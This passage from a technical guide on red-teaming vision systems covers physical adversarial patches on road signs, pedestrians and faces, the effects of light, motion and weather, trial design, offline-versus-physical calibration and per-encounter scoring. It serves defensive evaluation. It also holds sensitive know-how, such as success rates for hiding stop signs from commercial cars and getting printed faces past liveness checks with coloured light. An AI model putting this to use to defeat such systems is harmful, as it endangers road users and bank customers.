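In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a narrow adversarial ring that follows the edge of a traffic sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it than over the digits. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of −15, 0 and 15 degrees. The attacks succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time against the model they had optimised the ring for, and 43.3 to 51.7 per cent of the time against three other models. All four models read the unaltered signs correctly in the same positions, so distance and angle alone do not explain the errors.

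The success rate fell with distance but changed little with angle. The angle result is weak evidence, since a 15-degree turn narrows the pattern by only 3 per cent. The distances were also very short. A sign on A4 paper is at most 21 centimetres wide, so photographing it from 1.5 metres is like photographing a 60-centimetre road sign from about 4.3 metres. The ring's width was about 4 per cent of the picture's width, or roughly 2.4 centimetres on a 60-centimetre sign. With the camera in the calculation above, the ring would be about one pixel wide at 20 metres. Ji and colleagues also cropped each photograph before running the models, so no detector had to find the sign first.

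### Light as a condition

A printed colour changes with the light source because ink reflects the light that falls on it. Blue ink looks almost black under an orange sodium street lamp, which emits hardly any blue light. The camera's white balance corrects only part of this shift. Dim light makes the image noisier, and very bright light turns parts of it plain white (clipping). A low sun behind the car can cause glare on the sign, while a low sun behind the sign leaves its face in shade against a bright sky.

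Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested these effects on objects on a table, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. They placed a printed patch in the scene to stop the detector YOLOv3 from recognising the objects, then changed one factor at a time. For comparison, they repeated most of the changes on image files.

The printed patch lost its effect completely when the brightness was raised until the image clipped, but the digital patch worked at every brightness. The camera's exposure had been fixed to make clipping possible, and the brightest setting was 61 lux, far below daylight. A red team should therefore use the finding about clipping rather than the lux values, and check how often the car's automatic exposure lets a sign clip.

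Coloured light produced the largest gap between the physical and digital tests. In one comparison, the detector's accuracy (mAP) was 0.40 with the printed patch under a coloured lamp and 0.14, about 64 per cent lower, with the colour change made in software, so the software version exaggerated the patch's effect. Schack and colleagues had trained a small neural network to match the digital colours to the real photographs, but the gap remained. The lamp changed the brightness as well as the colour, which may explain part of the difference.

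The patch still worked when turned up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but it failed when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. A team should therefore record how far each sticker is rotated from upright.

### Light as an attack

Coloured light can also be the attack itself. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) shone coloured light on printed photographs of faces to get them past a liveness model. They searched for effective colours in software, then reproduced them with a lamp and photographed the prints with a phone on a tripod. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38 in total.

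Without coloured light, 7 per cent of the prints passed the liveness model. In the best arrangement, 96 per cent passed, and 88 per cent also passed the image-quality check and matched the right person. The attack worked best with the light 60 centimetres away, because closer light caused glare and more distant light left the photograph dark. With the most effective of three reusable colours, 95 per cent of prints passed when the lamp was 30 degrees to one side, but only 60 per cent passed when the camera was at that angle.

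The researchers don't report a test with a white lamp of the same brightness, so some of the gain may come from the extra light rather than its colour. A red team should add that control. It should also test genuine users under the same coloured light, because a service that rejects every purple image may stop the attack but also reject customers lit by a neon sign.

Two commercial liveness models did much better, accepting 10.6 and 3.2 per cent of 500 photographs. One reason is that commercial services often require a view of the area around the face, which reveals the edge of the paper. One of the two also frequently refused images taken in coloured light. But the researchers chose the colours, angles and distances at random for this test, while the 96 per cent came from the best laboratory arrangement. An attacker who could query the commercial models often enough to search for a good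 colour might succeed more often.

Whether light counts as a condition or an attack depends on who controls it. An applicant for a bank account controls the lamp, so the team may search for the colour of light that is worst for the system, keep it fixed and score it in new trials, as it would with a patch. An attacker at the roadside can't control the sun but can choose a sign that faces it at rush hour.

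### Motion

Images from a moving car's camera have blurred edges because objects shift across the image while the shutter is open. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a sign stands 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the car moves 14 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure and the sign shifts by about 5 pixels in the 1,280-pixel image. A 20-centimetre sticker on the sign is 22 pixels wide, so the blur covers about a fifth of its width. In bright sun, a 1-millisecond exposure would reduce the shift to about half a pixel.

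Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, measured how long a pedestrian stayed undetected as a car approached at about 7 km/h. A phone in the car filmed the person, who stood facing it with an A4 patch on the chest. From about 4 metres away, the detector YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds. Three older patches hid the person for 5 to 12 frames. The detector reliably found the person when a blank sheet of paper replaced the patch.

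Time undetected depends on speed, so a team should report distance as well. At 7 km/h, the car covers about 4.5 metres in 2.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, it would cover that distance in a third of a second, or about ten frames, even if motion blur did not weaken the patch.

The researchers focused on short range because they thought successful attacks from further away were unlikely to be dangerous. That is reasonable for a car moving slowly through a car park, which could stop within the last 4 metres, but not for one travelling at 50 km/h, which needs much more distance to brake. The result also appears to rest on one approach per patch, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not strictly control the weather, light and background.

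### Rain, fog and synthetic weather

Fog scatters light, which fades distant objects and lays a pale veil over them. A common approximation is:

contrast left = e^(−3 × distance ÷ visibility)

When visibility is 100 metres, a patch keeps 74 per cent of its contrast at 10 metres and 30 per cent at 40 metres. Rain is harder to describe with one formula because drops in the air scatter light, drops on the windscreen bend it, and wet paper reflects headlights.

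Real fog rarely comes on the day of a test, so teams often add weather to image files. Software for this usually offers five grades of severity, which look like a measurement but are only settings. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared the original and altered versions of 5,000 photographs to find out how strong each grade was. These are results for grade 3 in one widely used set of effects:

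| Effect at severity 3 | Structural change | Perceptual change |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.015 | 0.402 |
| Motion blur | 0.038 | 0.364 |
| Fog | 0.193 | 0.311 |

Structural change is 1 minus structural similarity, and perceptual change is a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. The fog is about 13 times as strong as the Gaussian blur by the structural measure but weaker by the perceptual one. A higher severity grade does not always mean a stronger effect, since simulated frost changed the image's structure less at severity 4 than at severity 3. Two programs can also use the name "Gaussian blur" for effects of very different strength.

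The taxonomy classifies each effect by both its cause and its appearance. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, and data transfer. Blur from a badly focused lens, a moving car and noise-removal software may look alike, but only the motion blur grows with the car's speed. A detector that works on images with Gaussian blur at severity 3 might still fail at 80 km/h.

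A car's owner can't tell which real fog is meant by a result such as "the attack survives fog at severity 3". To match the simulation to real fog, the team can photograph a test chart at several distances through the car's camera, in clear air and in real fog of known visibility. It then adjusts the software until the simulated images lose as much contrast as the real ones at each distance, and reports the visibility in metres. A simple filter that fades near and far objects equally will fail this comparison. Becker and colleagues stress that their own measures describe the image and not the effect on the detector. The same is true of this comparison, so the team still needs to run some attack trials in real fog.

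### Sweeps and factorial designs

A one-factor sweep changes one condition and holds the others constant, while a factorial design tests combinations of levels across several conditions. Published studies cover few combinations, and each study leaves out conditions that a vision system in a car or a bank would encounter every day.

| Study | Conditions varied | Conditions left out |
|---|---|---|
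| Schack and colleagues | Size, position, rotation, brightness and colour, one at a time | Weather, outdoor light, motion, other papers and printers |
| Ji and colleagues | Three distances combined with three angles | Night, weather, motion, steep angles, full-sized signs |
| Cao, Zhang and colleagues | Distance, during one slow approach | Higher speeds, night, rain, a moving or turned pedestrian |
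| Cao, Zhu and colleagues | Light colour, distance, and the angles of lamp and camera | A white lamp of equal brightness, hand movement |

Sweeps are good at finding limits, such as the distance at which a patch stops working. A car that drives towards a sign even performs a distance sweep on every run. But sweeps miss interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Take these invented success rates for a patch:

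| | 10 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 60% | 58% |
| Dusk | 55% | 15% |

A team that starts at noon and 10 km/h and changes one factor at a time finds that speed lowers the rate by 2 points and dusk lowers it by 5. It would expect about 53 per cent at dusk and 50 km/h, but the true rate is 15 per cent. The blur calculation shows how this can happen, since the camera needs a longer exposure at dusk and speed then causes more blur. Interactions can also help an attacker, as with a scratched lens cover that did almost nothing until a headlight shone on it.

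Factorial designs also make more use of each run. With 40 runs, a sweep of these two factors has about 13 for each of its three combinations, so it compares 13 noon runs with 13 dusk runs. A factorial design has 10 for each of its four combinations, so it compares 20 with 20. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and five factors with three levels each make 243. A sensible compromise is to sweep each factor with a few runs, drop those that make no difference and have no physical reason to interact with the others, and test the rest together at two levels each.

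### Running the trials outdoors

The team can choose the speed and the patch for each run, but not the weather. It therefore treats each spell of similar weather as a block and runs every combination of speed and patch within the block in random order. One wet block and one dry block aren't enough to measure the effect of rain, because the two will also differ in other ways. Using several blocks of each kind makes the team less likely to mistake those other differences for an effect of rain.

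Random order can still put most of the controls early in the day, so the team divides each block into short groups of runs and puts a blank-patch run at a random position in every group. If the reader starts missing signs with blank patches at four o'clock, the team knows that something besides the attack has changed.

Controls also affect how a team interprets results from bad weather. Suppose that on dry days the reader misses 80 per cent of signs with adversarial patches and 5 per cent of signs with blank patches, and that in heavy rain it misses 85 and 50 per cent. The attack success rate is slightly higher in rain, but the attack gain falls from 75 percentage points to 35 because rain alone causes many of the failures.

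Some variables are beyond the team's control, but it can log them:

- **Light:** lux at the sign and near the camera, cloud cover, and the sun's position, which the team can calculate from the time and place.
- **Weather:** rainfall, visibility, temperature, and wind strong enough to move the sign.
- **Car:** measured speed and distance for every frame, tyre pressure and load if they change the camera's height, and wiper setting.
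- **Camera:** exposure time, gain and white balance where the maker provides them, and the software version.

All the devices need synchronised clocks. At 80 km/h, a half-second error makes the car's logged position wrong by 11 metres.

With these records, the team can map the attack's operational envelope, the set of conditions under which it succeeds. The average over all conditions is a poor guide to the threat, because the attacker can wait for favourable ones. A patch that works only in low evening sun will fail in most trials but succeed on every clear evening, on any sign that faces west. The team should score the attack again in new runs under the most favourable conditions.

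## Using offline tests and checking them against physical trials

An offline test runs the model on stored or computer-generated images instead of a live camera. It can cover all 243 combinations of five factors with three levels each overnight, while a team on a track couldn't drive them all in a few days. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) tested patches on 14,651 road signs in five hours or less on one graphics processor. At five minutes each, the same number of track runs would take more than 150 eight-hour days.

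This speed is most useful for choosing which cases to test physically. Offline results are predictions, and published comparisons with physical trials show errors from less than 1 to almost 60 percentage points. The team therefore has to find out how wrong its own offline test is, and under which conditions.

### Five kinds of offline test

| Method | What is real | What the team can vary | Main cost |
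|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into a photograph | The background | Patch, size, position, rotation, brightness | Almost none |
| Photographs of printed patches | Everything in the picture | Only the model | Printing and photographing |
| Patch rendered to match a real sign | The sign, its surroundings and its light | Patch and choice of sign | Marking the outline of every sign |
| Simulator | Usually nothing | Everything, including weather, traffic and the car's reaction | Building varied scenes |
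| Reconstructed scene | The place and the object | Patch, camera position, angle and zoom | Photographing each place from many sides |

Pasting the patch into an image takes the least work of any method and is the easiest to get wrong. In many published tests, the patch is a bright square that faces the camera, even when the object behind it is turned away or in shade.

### Photographs of printed patches

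For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) designed 60 patches to make a detector report something that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of the printed patches in public places with their phones. Anyone can test a new detector on these pictures without printing anything.

The pictures are realistic, but nobody can go back and add more, and only 1.5 per cent of them, or about 15, show a patch from more than 45 degrees to the side. There are also no matching pictures with a blank card in place of the patch. The detectors often labelled round patches as kites or umbrellas and square ones as televisions or books, and a plain colourful card might have caused some of the same errors.

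Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into ordinary photographs. These are the percentages of pictures in which the detector reported the intended object, using the detector for which each patch was made:

| Detector | Pasted, all sizes | Printed, all sizes | Pasted, small | Printed, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

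Much of the large gap between pasted and printed patches in the first two columns comes from a difference in patch size. The pasted patches covered 5 to 25 per cent of the picture, while the printed ones usually covered about 2 per cent. Among small patches, those covering less than 10 per cent, the two kinds differed by only a few points on two detectors, and the printed patches did better on Faster R-CNN. Printing did seem to matter when any false detection counted as a success. By that measure, small pasted patches succeeded 80 per cent of the time on Faster R-CNN and small printed ones 41 per cent.

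A red team can build a similar collection by saving the camera's raw footage from every track run. Replaying that footage through updated software shows whether the update fixes the recorded failures, but not whether a patch optimised against the new software would work.

### Patches rendered into street photographs

REAP was the first large attempt to let testers apply any patch they chose to real pictures. Hingun and colleagues took a public collection of street photographs and worked out two transformations for each sign.

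The geometric transformation sets the patch's shape and position. The software finds the outline of the sign, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and picks four reference points. From these it calculates how a flat patch on that sign would look to the camera. Triangular signs get a simpler transformation because a triangle has only three corners.

The lighting transformation adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast:

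new pixel = α × patch pixel + β

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus β. On a dim sign where these percentiles are 0.2 and 0.6, white parts of the patch become 0.6 and black parts become 0.2.

To check the rendering, the researchers took 44 pairs of photos of real signs, with and without a printed patch, covering 11 signs in four scenes. They rendered the patch onto each clean photo and compared the result with the photo of the printed patch. The full perspective calculation placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than only moving and scaling the patch. The check measured how closely the rendered patches resembled the printed ones, but not whether a detector made the same mistakes on both.

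The researchers then compared their benchmark with the kind of synthetic test that earlier papers had used, in which a drawn sign appears at random positions on background photographs. They chose detection thresholds that made the detectors miss about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. These are some of the attack success rates for a 10-inch patch on Faster R-CNN:

| Sign shape | Drawn sign | Photographed sign |
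|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| Triangle | 99.5% | 65.7% |
| Circle | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Large rectangle | 84.8% | 10.2% |
| Medium rectangle | 50.8% | 34.0% |
| Average of all 11 shapes | 73.1% | 39.2% |

The synthetic test overstated the average and was also a poor guide to which signs to test first. It gave diamonds, triangles and circles almost the same score, and it ranked large rectangles above medium ones, the reverse of their order in the benchmark. Lighting explains part of the gap. Leaving out the lighting transformation raised the success rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and by 23 for another detector, YOLOF.

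However, both columns come from digital tests. The results for photographed signs are probably more realistic, but no physical attack trials confirm this. The benchmark also uses one standard American size for each sign shape, although the photographs come from around the world, so some patches are too large or too small for their signs.

### Simulators

Driving simulators such as CARLA let a team place the camera anywhere and change the weather. They can also show what happens after the detector fails, such as whether the simulated car brakes. But people have to build the scenes, which often look tidier than real streets. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of attacks on robots that follow written instructions, compares simulated and physical training videos. The physical videos had more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, which makes it harder for a patch made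 in one setting to work in the other.

Simulators are good at separating conditions that change together outdoors. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated a drone's view of vehicles with patterned roof decals meant to stop a model from marking out the vehicles in the image. With the camera almost directly overhead, the decals worked 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. The time of day mattered less, with success rates between 11 and 17 per cent.

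The same study shows how easily an offline test can overstate an attack's success. When the researchers optimised a separate printable pattern for each of 24 pictures, the attack succeeded in all 24. When they used one fixed decal for all vehicles, it succeeded in 10. A real decal can't change between pictures, so an offline test should use one fixed pattern throughout.

### Reconstructing a real scene

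*AdvScene*, a study from May 2026, puts a fixed patch into a three-dimensional copy of a real place:

1. The tester photographs the clean scene from many sides. Software rebuilds it from a large number of soft-edged coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. It adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the photographs, and can then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a picture.
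2. The tester picks one view, called the anchor, and optimises a patch for it with an existing attack method.
3. The software embeds the patch in the reconstructed scene.
4. The software draws the scene from many new positions, with and without the patch, and the tester runs the model on the results.

The third step is the hardest because only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like. Many arrangements of blobs can reproduce that view but look wrong from the side, for example because the patch floats in front of the sign. The software therefore recolours the blobs that already form the sign's surface, without moving them, and adds new ones for fine detail, keeping these close to a plane fitted to the sign. It also penalises changes outside the patch in the anchor view and in other views. Without the new blobs, the average colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333.

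The output is a map of the attack's operational envelope:

E = {θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is a set of nine numbers describing the viewing conditions, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under those conditions and 0 if it fails. Three of the numbers describe where the camera points, three describe its position relative to the object, and three describe its zoom and the position of the image on the sensor. For each scene, the researchers tried 91 values of each number with three variations in noise, which makes 2,457 pictures. They changed one number at a time, so the map could miss combinations such as a long distance with a steep angle.

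The researchers mapped 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs. Attacks usually succeeded mostly near the anchor view. Optimising the patch over random changes of view (expectation over transformation) widened the envelope far more than the printability or smoothness terms did. In the street scenes the envelopes were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The envelopes also differed between two detectors in the same scenes.

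When the researchers moved a patch to another scene with the same kind of object, it worked only slightly more often than no patch. A team that reconstructs one junction therefore can't assume that its results apply to another.

### A worked example of calibration

To check the method, the researchers printed patches and attached them to seven real objects: three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. They took about 305 pictures per scene. For each picture of a printed patch, software estimated the camera's position, and the researchers rendered the reconstructed scene from that position. They also made a pasted version by warping the flat patch to fit the view and laying it over a clean rendering. The target was an image classifier, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

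The table shows the success rates, with the error of each offline method in percentage points in brackets.

| Distance | Angle | Physical | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% (−12.6) | 58.55% (−4.0) |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% (+27.4) | 31.71% (+1.5) |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% (+59.7) | 0.00% (−0.2) |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% (−16.2) | 63.74% (+3.0) |
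| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% (−1.8) | 53.40% (+4.4) |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% (−11.3) | 61.63% (−5.3) |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% (−10.8) | 42.17% (+17.5) |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% (−11.9) | 34.79% (+14.6) |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% (+6.5) | 45.96% (+0.7) |

The largest error is in the third row. The printed patch almost never worked from close up and far to the side. The reconstruction predicted this correctly, but the pasted patch predicted success in about 60 per cent of pictures. The researchers attribute the error to pasting, which keeps the front-on look that a real patch loses at a steep angle.

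The pasted patch underestimated the physical success rate in six of the eight groups here, although many people treat digital results as an upper limit on what a printed patch can do. A team that relied on the digital results to rule out attacks from further than 3 metres would have been too optimistic.

The study reports 99.30 per cent agreement for the reconstruction, which is 100 minus the 0.7-point gap between the two overall rates, 45.96 and 45.26 per cent. This figure does not reflect the errors of 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres, partly because overestimates in some groups cancel underestimates in others. The average absolute error across the eight groups is 6.3 points for the reconstruction and 19.0 for the pasted patch. The reconstruction is still clearly better, but 6.3 points describes its error more accurately than 0.7.

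Overall success rates can also agree when the results for individual pictures differ. Suppose an attack succeeds in 45 of 100 physical pictures and in 46 of the matching renderings. If it succeeds in both versions of 40 pairs, the two versions agree in 89 of the 100 pairs, but if it succeeds in both versions of only 10, they agree in 29. The agreement score is 99 per cent in both cases, so a team with matched pairs should count how many of them agree.

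The study's more than 2,000 pictures show only seven objects. The table doesn't list the number of pictures or the objects in each group, and differences in these may explain why steep angles stopped the attack at under 1 metre but not at 1 to 3 metres.

Because of the errors beyond 3 metres, the researchers based their main conclusions on shorter distances. A sign reader has to work from tens of metres away, so its testers can't rely on this calibration. The researchers took no matched physical pictures for the 28 street scenes, so the maps for those scenes remain predictions. The reconstruction also leaves out changes in light, weather and motion blur, which a road test would include.

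### Whether offline tests rank attacks correctly

An offline test that gets success rates wrong can still be useful if it ranks the attacks correctly. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested this with face-paint patterns designed to prevent recognition. They used an image generator to add the patterns to 92 photographs of 32 people, then had three of the patterns painted on 20 volunteers. The table gives the average failure rate of ten face-recognition models.

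| Pattern | Generated images | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1% | 0.5% |
| Random | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Optimised stripes, restricted colours | 30.7% | 17.2% |
| Optimised chevrons, any colour | 73.8% | 19.8% |

The three patterns rank in the same order in both columns, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The chevrons' lead over the stripes shrank from 43 points in the generated images to less than 3 on painted faces. The chevrons were stronger against all ten models in the generated images, but the stripes were slightly stronger against three of them on painted faces. The simulation was good enough to separate optimised patterns from a random one, but not to choose between the two optimised ones.

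The lower rates may not be due to paint alone. The volunteers posed in steady light for high-quality pictures, which makes recognition easier, while the generated images started from photographs of public figures. Generating the same patterns on the volunteers' own unpainted photographs would have separated the two explanations.

Attacks sometimes rank differently in offline tests and physical trials. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. In the digital test, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 86 per cent and the roof patch by 73 per cent. Woo and Lee then filmed printed versions from about 40 metres up. With parked cars in sunshine, the roof patches lowered confidence by 71 to 75 per cent and the strips by 25 to 57 per cent.

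The choice of measure may have contributed to this reversal. When Woo and Lee scored the digital test by detection accuracy (mAP) instead of confidence, the roof patch already did slightly better, leaving mAP at 6.0 per cent against 7.5. A team should use the same measure offline and on the track, preferably one based on the failure it agreed on with the owner.

### From offline screening to a corrected result

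A team can combine the two kinds of test as follows:

1. Fix the patch, the definition of failure and a few broad groups of conditions, such as near and far by day and by night.
2. Run the attack and its controls offline in every case, and sort the cases into predicted failures and predicted passes of the system.
3. Draw a random sample from each list and run both samples physically in mixed order. The person judging the runs shouldn't know which list a case came from.
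4. Log the camera's position and the light in each run, then recreate the same conditions offline and compare the pair.
5. Calculate the error for each group of conditions.
6. Correct the offline result or restrict it to the conditions where it was accurate.

Testing only the predicted failures would show the offline test's false alarms but none of the failures it missed. Suppose the sign reader's team screens 400 cases, and the offline test predicts 60 failures and 340 passes. The team runs 40 of each on the track, and the sign reader fails in 24 of the predicted failures and 2 of the predicted passes. At those rates, it would fail in 36 of the 60 cases and 17 of the 340, or 53 in all. A team that skipped the predicted passes would miss those 17 failures, about a third of the total. The figure of 17 is rough, since 2 failures in 40 runs are consistent with about 2 to 57 failures among the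 340 cases.

Some predicted passes are wrong because the attack was weak. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on one of their models succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, which made the model look almost immune. After they changed how the optimiser worked, the success rate rose to 5.9 per cent. If a physical run contradicts a predicted pass, the team should look for similar cases and test those too.

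The physical sample has to be large enough to show an error in the offline prediction. Shrestha and colleagues predicted a success rate of 12.1 per cent from simulation. Their trials with printed decals detected no effect, but could only show that the physical rate was 13.3 per cent or less. That result is consistent with both an accurate simulation and a decal that never works. For an attack that succeeds about half the time, 30 independent runs give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and 100 runs give about 10. Few teams can do 100 runs in every group, so the groups should be broad. If track time is very limited, the laboratory set-up that Bagley and colleagues used, with a screen and cardboard cut-outs, can serve as an intermediate check.

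Correcting an offline result is reasonable only when the error is stable. In the reconstructed scenes, a team could subtract about 16 points from every estimate beyond 3 metres, then test the corrected figures on new objects. For the face patterns, the error varied from one pattern to another. The physical failure rate for the stripes was 56 per cent of the simulated one, but applying that ratio to the chevrons would predict a failure rate of 41 per cent on painted faces, about twice the real figure.

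When the error varies this much, the team should restrict its claim. For the reconstructed scenes, a defensible claim would be "Within 3 metres, offline success rates for this classifier were within 6 points of the physical rates in every group, based on seven objects." Beyond 3 metres, the team would rely only on the physical results.

How much calibration the face-verification service needs depends on the attack. An offline test of an injected face swap on the service's own models leaves out little except the app's compression and the live-session checks. A few complete sessions can show whether those change the outcome. Tests of printed glasses need the full procedure with volunteers.

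A calibration applies only to the camera, software and kind of attack that the team tested. After a software update, the team can replay its recorded footage immediately, but it should repeat a sample of the physical runs before it reuses the old error figures.

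## Scoring attacks at the level of the whole system

Most published success rates count pictures or video frames. But a driver passes a sign once, and a bank decides once whether to open an account. Testers should therefore measure success per encounter, meaning one car passing one sign or one person seeking access, however many frames and retries that takes.

### Why frame counts mislead

Driving software reacts to sequences of frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the approach lasts 200 frames, a detector that misses half of them at random has about a 0.6 per cent chance of missing 14 in a row, while one that misses only 14 frames (7 per cent) causes a crash every time if those misses are consecutive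 and come just before the car has to brake.

The distance to the missed object matters too. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) base their safety argument on patterns of errors over a drive, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of frames. They tie each pattern to a situation, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, because missing a distant car may do no harm.

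In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how attacks on a car's sign detector affect its driving. They filmed printed attacks on stop signs from 4 to 45 metres away and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The five pairings of attack and detector hid the sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames. In ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph, the car never overran the stop line, because the tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. The attacks failed partly because their designers had optimised them for individual frames. When the researchers redesigned them to account for the car's braking and the sign's apparent size, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

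### Attack gain per encounter

Attack gain, the difference between the failure rates with and without the attack, needs the same unit, so each rate should be a share of encounters. Suppose a team drives past a stop sign 120 times and counts the passes in which the car doesn't show the sign in time:

| Sign | Passes | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Blank patch | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |
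| Attack patch | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |

The attack gain is 55 points over the unaltered sign and 35 points over the blank patch. The 20-point difference comes from covering part of the sign, which an attacker could do with plain paper.

A control matters most when the attack is weak. In digital tests, Bagley and colleagues tested an older patch, made for the YOLOv2 detector, on several other models. On YOLOv2, the patch lowered detection accuracy (average precision) by 75 points, while random noise lowered it by 8. On YOLOv5x, the patch lowered it by 19 points and noise by 12, so more than half of the apparent transfer could be reproduced without an adversarial pattern.

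Subtraction also has a weakness, because if a blank patch already causes failure in 80 per cent of passes, no attack can gain more than 20 points over it. Liang and colleagues avoid this for image files by counting only the cases where a blank patch doesn't cause failure, but a team on a track can't repeat the same pass with a different patch. The team should report the counts for all three signs, so that readers can see when the control fails too often for an attack to add much.

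An attack that creates a false sign needs another control. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a patch that makes classifiers report a toaster, and compared it with an ordinary picture of a toaster. For a false stop sign, the equivalent is a plain poster of a stop sign. If the poster works equally well, the car's weakness is that it treats pictures of signs as real signs, and the attacker doesn't need to optimise anything.

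### The test of commercial sign readers

The best evidence on complete commercial systems is a study of four car models that Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They reproduced three published hiding attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) and built each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, giving five pairings of car and sign. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model and car-sign pairing three times.

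The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure, where the cars could not have taken the signs from a stored map. Each run began farther from the sign than the car's normal detection distance of about 50 metres. A hiding attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit at the moment of passing. In every run with unaltered signs, the cars displayed them.

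| Car | Signs it reads | Combinations tested | Successful combinations | Remembers a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop, speed limit | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The two successful attacks, RP₂ built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, both targeted C2's stop-sign function and worked in all three runs. They account for the overall success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The transfer rates reported in those papers were also a poor guide to which attacks would work on the cars. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8 per cent, but fooled none of the cars, while RP₂ had the lowest, 18.9 per cent, and fooled one.

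The study reports no runs with a blank patch. But RP₂ built on YOLOv5 and SIB built on Faster R-CNN both failed against the same stop-sign function, so covering part of the sign probably doesn't fully explain the two successes.

All runs took place in a narrow range of conditions, on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux and 5 mph. Three repeats are too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that usually does. Testing a single car still took more than two hours, and the researchers estimated that 30 repeats would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed. They also estimated that their results apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts each brand's total sales, although they tested only one model per brand, so it assumes that a brand's other models behave the same way.

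### How the cars remember signs

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory in every trial. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location, which the researchers call spatial memorisation.

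With this kind of memory, the car needs to detect a sign clearly only once, anywhere on its approach, which makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to create.

However, memory may not be the main cause of the low success rate. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it had no such memory, and the only car the attacks fooled did have it. Patterns made for research models may have transferred badly to most of the cars.

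### Two formulas for a car with a memory

Suppose the car can detect a sign from d metres away, travels at v metres a second and needs t seconds to memorise what it sees. It covers vt metres in that time, so the approach contains m = d ÷ (vt) memory segments.

To hide the sign, the attack has to succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent, the chance of this is the product of the chances of success in each one. To create a false sign, the attack has to succeed in at least one segment, so its chance of success is 1 minus the chance that it fails in all of them, which is the product of the chances of failure in each one.

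Researchers usually measure success over n equal distance ranges, such as every 5 metres, and not over memory segments. Each range then contains m ÷ n segments, which becomes the exponent:

SysHA = product over all ranges of f<sub>i</sub><sup>d/(nvt)</sup>

SysAA = 1 − product over all ranges of (1 − f<sub>i</sub>)<sup>d/(nvt)</sup>

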